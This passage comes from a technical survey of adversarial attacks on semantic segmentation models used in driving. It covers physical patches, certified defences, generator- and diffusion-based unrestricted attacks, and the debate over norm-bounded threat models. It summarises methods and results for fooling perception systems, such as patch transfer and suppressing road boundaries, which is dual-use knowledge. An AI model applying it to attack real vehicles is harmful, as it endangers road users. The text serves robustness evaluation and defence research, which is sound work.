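Patches optimised without EOT do more damage here than EOT patches because they always sit at the centre of the image, which makes the task easier. This advantage disappeared in CARLA, where Nesti and colleagues put the patches on virtual billboards 7.5 metres wide and tested three networks in three scenes. Patches without EOT lowered the mIoU by at most 0.02 compared with a random pattern, while EOT patches lowered it by 0.01 to 0.10 and scene-specific patches by 0.02 to 0.13.

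Nesti and colleagues write that the scene-specific attack beat EOT in almost all combinations of scene and network. To two decimal places, mIoU was lower under the scene-specific attack in four of the nine combinations, equal in four and higher in one. The advantage was clearer in the follow-up study by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, which put patches on two billboards at once. There, the scene-specific patches lowered mIoU more than the EOT patches did in all nine combinations. Their largest reduction was 0.16, compared with 0.03 for EOT.

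Splitting a patch in two can strengthen an attack even when the total area stays the same. On Cityscapes, with one patch of 300 × 600 pixels, the mIoU was 0.43 for ICNet and 0.53 for DDRNet. With two smaller patches, one in each half of the image, it fell to 0.21 and 0.35. Against BiSeNet, however, the single patch worked better at smaller sizes.

For the physical test, the researchers drove through their city with a dashboard camera and collected 1,000 images. They optimised a patch against ICNet on these images, printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster and drove towards it. The poster altered a significant area of the label map, and this area grew as the car approached, but regions far from the poster kept their labels.

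Rossolini and colleagues could not compute mIoU because these images had no annotations. They painted the poster white in each frame and counted the pixels outside it whose predicted labels changed. In most of the earlier frames, fewer than 15% of those outside pixels changed. They also tested a detector based on unusually strong activations inside the network. It flagged two frames taken close to the poster but missed an earlier one in which the poster had disturbed several areas.

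Nesti and colleagues conclude that real-time networks are fairly robust to physical patches, but their real-world test is weak evidence for this because it used only one poster, one network and one street. The poster had about a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards, and the researchers note that it was smaller than billboards that could legally stand beside a road.

### Erasing a class with a patch

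Rossolini and colleagues also tried to change the predictions for chosen classes, using two patches with the combined area of a 300 × 600 patch. Patches made for a single image relabeled road as sidewalk almost completely on DDRNet, where the IoU of road fell from 0.97 to 0.00, but hardly on ICNet, where it fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Replacing pedestrian labels with those of their surroundings partly worked on all three real-time networks. On DDRNet, the IoU of pedestrians fell from 0.65 to 0.26.

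Patches meant to erase pedestrians from the segmentation of every image mostly failed. The IoU of pedestrians fell from 0.76 to 0.73 on ICNet, from 0.85 to 0.70 on BiSeNet and from 0.89 to 0.88 on DDRNet. Metzen and colleagues had hidden most pedestrian pixels with one perturbation for all images. Their perturbation covered the whole image and so reached every pedestrian directly, whereas a patch has to influence pedestrians at unpredictable distances.

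### How far the damage spreads, and to which models

In these tests, how far a patch's effect spreads depends on the network. The EOT patches ruined PSPNet's entire prediction. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, show a small patch changing a Swin transformer's labels over a large part of an image. They suggest that transformers may be more vulnerable because self-attention lets every part of the image influence every other. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) likewise found that when the attack had a chosen target map, an undefended model's output followed it almost everywhere.

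Patches have usually been weak against models other than the one they were made for. In Nesti and colleagues' tests, a 200 × 400 patch optimised on BiSeNet cut that network's mIoU to 0.29, but patches optimised on the other networks left it between 0.54 and 0.58, close to the 0.61 measured with a random pattern.

In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a patch to overcome this. They optimised it first against the transformer SegFormer, then against SegFormer and the convolutional network PIDNet-S together, with a term that encourages the two networks' gradients to point the same way. The table shows its effect on four networks it was not trained on, using Cityscapes images and a 200 × 200 pixel patch. For comparison, the table also includes a patch trained on PIDNet-S alone, from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous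 Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Clean | Random pattern | Shekhar and colleagues | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.604 |

The older patch has no more effect on these networks than a random pattern, while OmniPatch lowers their mIoU by 10 to 17% of its clean value. PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L are larger versions of a network used in training, so the two BiSeNets are the better test of transfer. For each image, Aggarwal and colleagues place OmniPatch in an area where SegFormer is uncertain, typically around a pole, which is an advantage a poster would not have. They have not yet tested it physically, and they concede that the pattern is conspicuous.

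### Do the covered pixels count?

A patch hides what is behind it, so if the evaluator keeps the original label map, even a plain grey square makes a model "wrong" at the covered pixels. The evaluator can keep the old labels for these pixels, relabel them to match the patch's surface, or exclude them from scoring like void pixels.

Rossolini and colleagues exclude the pixels covered by the patch from their evaluation on Cityscapes but count them in CARLA. The difference is reasonable because the simulated billboard is already part of the CARLA scene and its label map. A poster on the billboard does not change the correct label, so a wrong label there is a real error.

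The choice affects the results. The next table gives the Cityscapes mIoU from the two studies for patches of 300 × 600 pixels (8.6% of the image).

| Model | Clean | Nesti and colleagues: random / EOT | Rossolini and colleagues: random / EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.22 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.76 / 0.53 |

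The random pattern lowers ICNet's score by 0.18 in the earlier study but by only 0.03 in the later one, so the earlier figures probably include the covered pixels. Any opaque rectangle would cause a good deal of the fall from 0.78 to 0.38, so the adversarial pattern accounts for only part of it.

Covering part of an object can affect the score even when the covered pixels are left out. If a patch hides the lower half of a bus, the model may mislabel the visible half because it has less information. Testing a random or white patch in the same place controls for this, and the difference between the two results outside the patch is the effect of the adversarial pattern.

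Attacks on chosen objects need the same care. Suppose a pedestrian fills 20,000 pixels and a patch covers 8,000 of them. The model mislabels all the covered pixels and 3,000 of the 12,000 that remain visible. The changed fraction $A$ is then 55% over the whole pedestrian but 25% over the visible part, and only the second figure measures the attack on the labels. If the patch covers the pedestrian completely, the second figure is undefined, and the attacker has hidden the person from human observers as well as from the model.

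### A certified defence

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing patch defences, which tried to clean up the image before it reached the model. The paper also proposed the first certified defence against patches. Yatsura and colleagues extended certification to segmentation with Demasked Smoothing, which hides parts of the image instead of adding noise as randomized smoothing does. It then uses an inpainting model to guess the missing content and segments each completed image. If a mask completely hides a patch, the patch cannot affect the segmentation for that mask.

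The method can give two guarantees. Certified recovery means that a pixel keeps its label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the patch, and make five masked copies, each showing every fifth column.
2. Fill in and segment each copy, then take a majority vote at every pixel.
3. Certify the pixels where all five votes agree.

A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy, so the patch can change at most two votes at any pixel. The other three still form a majority. In general, if a patch can affect $T$ copies, the method needs at least $2T+1$ of them. However, each copy hides about 80% of the image, so much of the segmentation is guesswork.

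Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee but reduces accuracy less. It leaves the model's ordinary output unchanged. Each masked copy of the image hides only one strip, and the strips are placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. A pixel passes if its ordinary label matches its label in every copy. If a pixel passes on the clean image and a patch then changes its ordinary label, the copy that hides the patch still gives the old label, and the method raises an alert because the labels disagree. An attacker can cause alerts but cannot change the label of such a pixel undetected.

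The table gives results with column masks. Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels that are certified with the right label, averaged over classes. Yatsura and colleagues use recall because a bound on mIoU would need a limit on how many uncertified pixels might become false positives, and they have no useful one.

| Dataset and model | Guarantee | Patch area | Clean mIoU | Certified and correct pixels | Certified recall |
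|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | detection | 1% | 53.08% | 63.55% | 32.55% |
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | recovery | 0.5% | 24.92% | 46.22% | 12.98% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | detection | 1% | 37.76% | 47.09% | 26.80% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | recovery | 0.5% | 21.94% | 29.51% | 11.13% |

With recovery, BEiT-B, a transformer, loses more than half its clean mIoU. Detection doesn't reduce clean mIoU, but it raises false alerts at about 20% of pixels on clean images, which a driving system would have to handle. The low recall shows that the certified pixels belong mostly to large classes. Part of this is unavoidable, because the recovery guarantee requires the original labels even for pixels behind the patch. If a patch completely covers a small object, nothing in the image reveals what those labels were.

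Both guarantees also assume a single patch of known maximum size. Two patches could change four of the votes, so recovery would need nine copies, each showing a ninth of the image. For detection, one strip may not be able to cover two patches that are far apart. The size limit applies to the patch's area in the image, which depends on the camera's distance. A poster that fills 0.5% of the frame at one distance fills about 2% at half that distance.

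## Unrestricted attacks and the question of the correct label map

In a patch attack, the original label map stays correct outside the patch. An unrestricted attacker may instead generate a completely new image that nobody has annotated, so evaluators need to know its correct label map before they can call a model's prediction wrong.

### The oracle definition

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) proposed the unrestricted threat model for image classifiers. In its example, an attacker could manufacture a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. People would still recognise a stop sign, so a classifier that does not has made an error, even though there is no original image from which to measure a distance.

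Their definition relies on an oracle, an idealised judge that gives the correct label of an image. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x')$ the oracle's label for image $x'$, and $f(x')$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : f(x') \ne o(x') \,\}$$

For ordinary perturbation attacks, the definition adds a fixed set $\mathcal{T}$ of test images:

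$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : \exists\, x \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x) = o(x) = o(x') \ne f(x') \,\}$$

Each image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is close to a test image that the classifier labels correctly. The two images have the same correct label, but the classifier gives them different labels. Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. The set $\mathcal{A}_u$ also includes any unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, because membership does not require an attacker to have done anything.

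Song and colleagues found such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator network, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Their generator also takes a class as input, such as the digit 7. The attack searches for random numbers $z$ that produce an image the target classifier mislabels. Its loss also keeps $z$ near a random starting point, so that the attack does not keep finding the same image. Another part of the loss requires a second classifier to recognise the intended class.

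The second classifier stands in for the oracle during the search, but it can be wrong too. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that this classifier's agreement does not ensure that an image looks realistic to people, so the method needs human evaluation. Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority's answer as the truth. Workers could also answer that an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class.

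The unrestricted attack produced handwritten digits to fool a classifier certified so that perturbations of up to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The attack succeeded 88.8% of the time. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the certificate, which covers a different threat model.

All the generated digits fooled the classifier by design, so the 88.8% is the share of digits that the workers gave the intended label. For the digit 1, this share was only 57.3%. The class given to the generator was therefore often not the correct label for the image it produced.

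### Two definitions for segmentation, and a repair

Shen and colleagues adapted the oracle to segmentation for their attack AdvSPADE. Their oracle gives a label $o_i(x')$ for each pixel $i$, which takes the place of the annotated label in the pixel error (with $d$ and $m_i$ as before):

$$e(x') = \frac{\#\{\, i : m_i(x') \ne o_i(x') \,\}}{d}$$

They define two kinds of adversarial example, with $\theta$ set to 0.95:

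$$\text{unrestricted:}\quad x' \in \mathcal{O},\quad e(x') > \theta$$

$$\text{restricted:}\quad x' \in \mathcal{O},\quad \exists\, x \in \mathcal{O}:\ \|x'-x\| < \epsilon,\quad e(x') > \theta$$

As written, the two definitions describe the same set. The restricted definition requires a realistic image $x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, and $x'$ itself meets this requirement at distance zero. Requiring $x$ and $x'$ to differ would not help, because changing one colour value by a tiny amount gives a second realistic image. The flaw does not affect the experiments, because Shen and colleagues started their norm-bounded attacks from particular images with known label maps.

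The definition of $\mathcal{A}_p$ already contains the repair. It fixes a starting image from the data and requires the altered image to have the same correct label. It also requires the model to be right about the starting image, which is too strict for segmentation because models nearly always get some pixels wrong. It is enough to require that the clean error does not exceed the threshold. For a test image $x$ with $e(x) \le \theta$, the restricted adversarial examples are then

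$$\mathcal{A}_{\epsilon,\theta}(x) = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon,\ o(x') = o(x),\ e(x') > \theta \,\}$$

The starting image cannot belong to this set, because its error is too low. A night scene generated from scratch can be an unrestricted example but not a restricted one, since it may be far from every test image.

The requirement that the correct label map stay the same matters even for small budgets. For example, a distant pole might have a grey value of 120 against a sky of 136, on the 0–255 scale. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, an attacker can set both to 128, which makes the pole invisible to people as well as to the model. A model that labels the pole's pixels as sky is then correct for the altered image, although its output differs from the original map.

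Poursaeed and colleagues exclude natural images from their set of adversarial examples, which avoids the problem of an image serving as its own starting point. "Natural" has to mean something narrower than "realistic" here, because a photograph with an invisible perturbation looks realistic and the definition should cover it. Excluding natural images would be unsuitable for unrestricted attacks, because a real photograph of a street in misleading light could never count as an adversarial example.

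| Definition | Starting image | Distance limit | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, unrestricted | none | none | oracle, for the new image |
| Song and colleagues, perturbation-based | a test image the model gets right | $\epsilon$ | oracle, the same for both images |
| Shen and colleagues, unrestricted | none | none | oracle, for the new image |
| Shen and colleagues, restricted | any realistic image, even the new one itself | $\epsilon$, but without effect | oracle, for the new image |
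| Poursaeed and colleagues | a natural image, while the new one must not be natural | $\epsilon$ | label map of the starting image |
| Repaired restricted definition | a test image with error at most $\theta$ | $\epsilon$ | oracle, the same for both images |

### How AdvSPADE generates an image

AdvSPADE builds on SPADE, a GAN that turns a label map into a photograph-like image. SPADE feeds the map into the generator's normalisation layers, which preserves details of the layout that the network would otherwise lose. Shen and colleagues added the segmentation model under attack to the training process:

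1. An encoder network reduces a real photograph to a mean and a variance, which determine how to draw the random numbers $z$. Different draws give the same scene different colours and textures.
2. The generator $G$ takes $z$ and the photograph's label map $y$ and produces a new image.
3. Three discriminators compare the new image with real ones, taking the label map into account.
4. The segmentation model $S$, whose weights stay fixed, labels the new image. The more its output differs from $y$, the lower the generator's loss.

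The attack loss is

$$L_{ATK} = -\mathbb{E}_z \log \text{Dice}\big(S(G(z,y)),\, y\big)$$

where Dice is a loss near 0 when the predicted map matches $y$ and near 1 when the two hardly overlap. The generator and encoder minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_{GAN} + 10\,L_{FM} + 10\,L_{VGG} + 0.05\,L_{KLD} + \lambda\,L_{ATK}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 10 for Cityscapes and 70 for ADE20K. $L_{GAN}$ rewards images that the discriminators classify as real, and $L_{KLD}$ keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard normal. $L_{FM}$ and $L_{VGG}$ compare the generated image with the real photograph, using features from the discriminators and from a pretrained classifier. AdvSPADE therefore has no distance limit, but its training penalises images that differ greatly in content from the photograph.

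These penalties also raise the attack's success rate. On Cityscapes, it fell from 84.4% to 57.6% without $L_{FM}$ and to 56.0% without $L_{VGG}$. The images also became less realistic by Shen and colleagues' measure.

Song and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and search for a suitable $z$ for each image. Shen and colleagues tried this search on SPADE with 256 random numbers and found it much weaker than their own attack, AdvSPADE. They argue that so few numbers limit the variety of images the search can produce. AdvSPADE changes the generator's weights instead. The trained generator then produces an adversarial image in a single pass, but the attacker has to train a new one to target a different model.

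### How much damage it does

The table gives the results for the models that AdvSPADE targeted in training. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

| | Cityscapes, DRN-D-105 | ADE20K, UPerNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU on real photographs | 0.756 | 0.420 |
| mIoU on plain SPADE images | 0.620 | 0.403 |
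| mIoU on SPADE images after a search for $z$ | 0.461 | not tested |
| mIoU on AdvSPADE images | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| AdvSPADE success rate | 84.4% | 57.7% |
| FID of plain SPADE images | 62.9 | 33.9 |
| FID of AdvSPADE images | 67.3 | 53.5 |

On Cityscapes, the attack lowers the model's score from 0.620 to 0.010. The drop from 0.756 to 0.620 occurs without any attack, because the model does worse on SPADE's images than on photographs.

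Shen and colleagues describe the increase in FID as slight, which is fair for Cityscapes (7%) but not for ADE20K (58%). They trained the ADE20K generator for only half as long as SPADE's developers had, which may account for part of the increase.

The FID does not clearly distinguish AdvSPADE from a norm-bounded attack either. On Cityscapes, PGD with a budget of 8 on plain SPADE images gave an mIoU of 0.022 and an FID of 69.2, both close to AdvSPADE's figures, though PGD's success rate was only 43.4%. The same attack succeeded half as often on real photographs, so generated images seem to be easier to attack.

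The images also fooled models that AdvSPADE had not trained against. The next table shows the mIoU of four such models on ADE20K.

| Model | Plain SPADE images | AdvSPADE images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.317 | 0.110 |
| PPM-18 | 0.362 | 0.102 |
| UPerNet-50 | 0.395 | 0.096 |
| PPM-101 | 0.409 | 0.078 |

Transfer was weaker on Cityscapes. Shen and colleagues compared AdvSPADE with the search for $z$ and found that mIoU fell by about 0.15 with AdvSPADE and 0.03 with the search.

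### Is the input label map correct?

All these scores use the input map $y$ as the correct label map of the generated image, although nobody annotated the images. The map may not match the image, because the attack loss can reward mismatches. If the generator draws pavement where the map has road, and the model correctly labels it pavement, the loss counts this as an error. The discriminators and feature losses discourage such mismatches but cannot rule them out.

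Shen and colleagues considered it too slow to have human workers label pixels, so they had them check label maps instead. They selected 250 adversarial images from each dataset and paired each one with a label map. Half of the pairs matched, and workers had to say whether each image and its map were consistent. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority was right for 94.4% of Cityscapes pairs and 98.0% of ADE20K pairs.

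Guessing would give 50%, so the images clearly resemble their maps. But a worker can recognise a matching pair from the general layout, such as a road in the middle with cars on the left, without checking any outline. If the wrong maps came from other scenes, a glance would usually be enough. The test therefore tells us little about how many pixels are mislabelled in $y$.

We can still work out how much such errors could matter. Let $v$ be the share of pixels at which $y$ differs from the oracle's map, and let $e_y(x')$ be the error measured against $y$. A pixel can count differently in the two error measures only if the two maps disagree there, so

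$$|\,e(x') - e_y(x')\,| \le v$$

Suppose 10% of the labels in $y$ are wrong for the generated image. If more than 95% of the model's labels differ from $y$, then more than 85% are wrong for the image, so AdvSPADE's attacks on its target models still count as successful even if the map is fairly inaccurate. Weaker effects are less certain, because a measured error of 15% could correspond to a true error anywhere from 5% to 25%. Mismatched maps could also explain part of the drop in mIoU from photographs to plain SPADE images.

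Annotators could estimate $v$ without outlining every object. If they named the class at 100 random points in each of 250 images, the 25,000 answers would show how often $y$ is wrong. The same test on real photographs would give a baseline, which is particularly important for ADE20K, where even one annotator's label maps differed noticeably between sessions.

### When objects move

A generated scene can match its map in layout while objects sit a few pixels away from their labels. Suppose the input map has a vertical pole 10 pixels wide, but the generator draws it one pixel further to the right. A perfect model labels the pole where it now stands. Compared with the old map, its prediction has 9 correct columns of pole pixels, one false positive and one false negative, so

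$$\text{IoU} = \frac{9}{9+1+1} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82$$

For an object $w$ pixels wide that moves sideways by $k$ pixels, with $k \le w$, a perfect model scores $(w-k)/(w+k)$.

| Shift | Pole, 10 pixels wide | Car, 200 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 pixels | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 5 pixels | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 10 pixels | 0.00 | 0.90 |

A shift between the image and its label map lowers IoU most for thin objects. Pixel accuracy barely changes, since a one-pixel sideways shift of a pole 500 pixels high affects 1,000 pixels, or about 0.05% of a full-size Cityscapes image. An evaluator who looks only at IoU might conclude that a model is especially vulnerable to attacks on poles when it has made no mistake.

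If an attacker shifts or rotates a whole photograph, the evaluator can apply the same transformation to the label map and mark pixels that enter from outside the frame as void. The evaluator can't correct the label map this way when the attacker uses a generator, because a generator can move each object by a different amount or change its shape.

Chen and colleagues' attacks on chosen objects moved people in the predicted map but not in the image, so the original label map remained correct and any prediction that moved a person was an error. When an attack moves objects in the image, the original label map becomes wrong and the evaluator needs a new one.

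### Diffusion-based attacks

Newer generators are often diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. An attacker can influence these steps. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (July 2026), Bouras, Makris and colleagues applied this idea to LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They arrange each scan as a 64 × 1024 image whose pixels store distances, and a segmentation model labels every pixel.

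Their diffusion model generates such a scan from a label map in 50 steps, working on a compressed version called the latent. It runs normally for the first half, so that the overall scene takes shape. After each later step, the attack converts the latent $\hat{z}$ into a range image, computes the segmentation model's cross-entropy loss $L$ against the input map, and moves the latent in the direction that increases the loss:

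$$z = \hat{z} + s\,\frac{\nabla L(\hat{z})}{\|\nabla L(\hat{z})\|_2}$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the attack. The only randomness in the process is the initial noise, so running it again with the same noise and label map but without the attack gives a clean scan for comparison.

The table shows the effect on CENet, which guided the attack, and on RangeNet++, which did not. The drops are percentages of each model's mIoU on the clean generated scans. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and the Chamfer distance measures how far the attack moved the scanned surfaces.

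| Attack | Drop, CENet | Drop, RangeNet++ | FRID | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 | – |
| Diffusion, $s = 3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, $s = 6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion, $s = 10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 | 1.38 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon = 0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon = 0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 | 0.18 |

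Bouras and colleagues emphasise that the diffusion attack at $s = 6$ transfers better to RangeNet++ than SegPGD at a budget of 0.004, with similar realism. That advantage depends on the budget they chose for SegPGD. At 0.016, SegPGD does more damage to both models than the diffusion attack at any of the three strengths, and its FRID is lower than the diffusion attack's at $s = 6$ and $s = 10$.

The drops also start from a very low baseline. CENet has an mIoU of only 9.19% on the clean generated scans, so a relative drop of 64.2% takes it to about 3.3%. RangeNet++ starts at 18.91%. Bouras and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' training on real scans. Another possible cause is that the generated scans match their input maps poorly. RangeNet++ reaches an IoU of 68.5% for cars, so the maps cannot be entirely wrong, but nobody checked them.

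Bouras and colleagues report the relative drop to separate the effect of the attack from the quality of the generator. This works only if the correct label map stays the same under attack. The diffusion attack changes the scene's geometry, as measured by Chamfer distance, far more than SegPGD does at either budget in the table. When a surface moves, the labels of some pixels should change, so part of the measured drop may come from predictions that are correct for the altered scene.

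According to Bouras and colleagues, earlier diffusion-based unrestricted attacks on segmentation covered only three-dimensional point clouds. For camera images, they cite one unrestricted attack, AdvSPADE, from 2019.

Two other recent attacks on camera images come close. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, present SegRMT, which aims to imitate real-world distortions. It keeps the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to a set threshold. On the 0–1 scale, an image with $n$ colour values has

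$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}$$

A minimum PSNR is therefore equivalent to a maximum $\ell_2$ norm. At 30 decibels, for example, the root-mean-square change per colour value is about 8/255. By this measure SegRMT is a restricted attack, although its changes look different from ordinary adversarial noise.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate attacks without a pixel limit. The target model takes images from cameras around a car and outputs lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings as lines on a map, rather than a segmentation. The attack, MIRAGE, converts real images into the diffusion model's latent form and searches nearby for variations such as shadows or wet roads. It conditions the diffusion model on the true road layout to keep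 the correct answer fixed.

MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections, compared with 72% for PGD. It also made the model detect 1.88 additional boundaries per scene, which PGD and a patch attack failed to do. Median filtering, a simple way to smooth an image, restored 80.7% of the detections that PGD had suppressed but only 35.7% of those that MIRAGE had suppressed.

False boundaries can again make it unclear which label map is correct. If people would also take a mark in the altered image for the edge of the road, the model has not necessarily made an error. Conditioning on the true layout makes this less likely, but only human judgements of the boundaries themselves could show whether it has happened. Wang and colleagues instead asked two vision-language models whether the scenes looked realistic. The models judged 80 to 84% of MIRAGE's images realistic, compared with 96 to 99%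 of the originals.

### Do the images look real to people?

The definitions also require an unrestricted adversarial example to look realistic. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether images from six attacks on an ImageNet classifier do. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 attacked images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

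Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2, and all six attacks failed it. They chose this test because finding no significant difference between two groups does not show that the groups are the same, as the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

| Attack | Type | Success rate on the classifier | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images |
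|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Even for AdvPP, the most convincing attack, the gap is 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted difference. AdvPP also fooled the classifier least often, while NCF, which had the lowest rating, fooled it most often. The classifier was adversarially trained, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling it may have required more obvious changes. Subtler changes might fool an ordinary segmentation model.

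The participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. An image can look modified and keep its correct label, as when a lizard has strange red patches. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example does require that people most often give the original and the altered image the same label. To apply this definition to segmentation, evaluators would have to check the label of every pixel, or at least of a sample of pixels.

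SCOOTER does not test AdvSPADE, but it shows that the AdvSPADE study lacks a comparison with natural images, even though Shen and colleagues say that people cannot distinguish their images from natural ones. Apart from the matching test, their workers only chose between an AdvSPADE image and a plain SPADE image for the same label map. They preferred AdvSPADE in 68.4% of cases on Cityscapes and 75.2% on ADE20K, but an image can be preferred to a plain SPADE image and still look artificial.

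The workers' preference also conflicts with the FID, which is better for plain SPADE on both datasets. Fazlija and colleagues found a similar conflict using a Fréchet distance based on a newer feature extractor. NCF scored as the most realistic of the six attacks and AdvPP as the least, the reverse of the human ratings.

Sample size may explain part of that reversal. Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small sets of images, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP produced about 240. By kernel distance, which is less sensitive to sample size, SemAdv and AdvPP were the two most realistic attacks, and they also had the highest human ratings. AdvSPADE's FID is therefore weak evidence about how its images look to people.

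Vision-language models are not a safe substitute for human raters either. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same images to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated AdvPP's images at +0.50 on average, compared with −0.52 from the participants. It rated only 29% of AdvPP's images negatively. Different models judged MIRAGE's scenes, but they too may have accepted images that people would recognise as altered.

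## The dispute over which threat models are meaningful

Whether an attacked image has to look real depends on whom the attacker has to deceive. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed defences against small perturbations and found well over fifty papers with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm bound. Few discussed which real attacker would have to obey such rules.

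Gilmer and colleagues propose sorting attackers by the inputs they can supply. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in segmentation.

| Attacker's options | Starting image | Limit | In segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given | people cannot see the change | attack within a small epsilon ball |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given | the content stays the same | any change that keeps the correct label map |
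| Non-suspicious input | free choice | looks real | unrestricted attack |
| Content-constrained input | free choice | contains what the attacker needs | any scene with a pedestrian whom the model misses |
| Unconstrained input | free choice | none | any image at all |

They treat the need to build an attack physically as a separate constraint, which can apply to any row.

### The case for norm balls

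The argument for testing models inside norm balls has four premises:

1. A test needs a clear rule for which altered images count, and anyone can compute an image's distance from its starting point.
2. Images very close to the starting image have the same correct label map, so nobody has to annotate them.
3. The ball has an exact mathematical definition, so a proof can cover every image in it.
4. A change too small to see does not alter what a scene shows, so a model that fails under such changes has learned flawed features.

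The premise that small perturbations leave labels unchanged goes back to early work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the three intended norm balls as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would generalise. The premise saves an especially large amount of annotation work in segmentation, where the labels of a single Cityscapes image, about two million, apply to every image in the ball. It holds only for a small perturbation budget, since even 8/255 can be enough to hide a faint pole from people.

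Halmosi and colleagues regard invisible perturbations as a security problem, but consider them more important as a clue to fundamental flaws in the features that models learn.

Gilmer and colleagues reply that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need such changes and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright detection, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Subtlety can help an attacker stay undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle attack can still try an obvious one.

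Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. If an image shifts sideways by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a dark pole might change from 50 to 200 on the 0–255 scale. Hardly anyone would see the shift, but that pixel's change of 150 is almost 19 times a budget of 8. *ScoreAdv* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to attack image classifiers, attributes the growing interest in unrestricted attacks to this weakness of norms.

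These objections apply to the norm ball as a description of an attacker. The ball still has an exact definition and can still be used in proofs, but that does not make robustness easy to measure. Checking that an image lies in the ball takes one subtraction per colour value, but finding the worst image in it is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported. Later attacks showed the same for the segmentation models trained on half-attacked batches.

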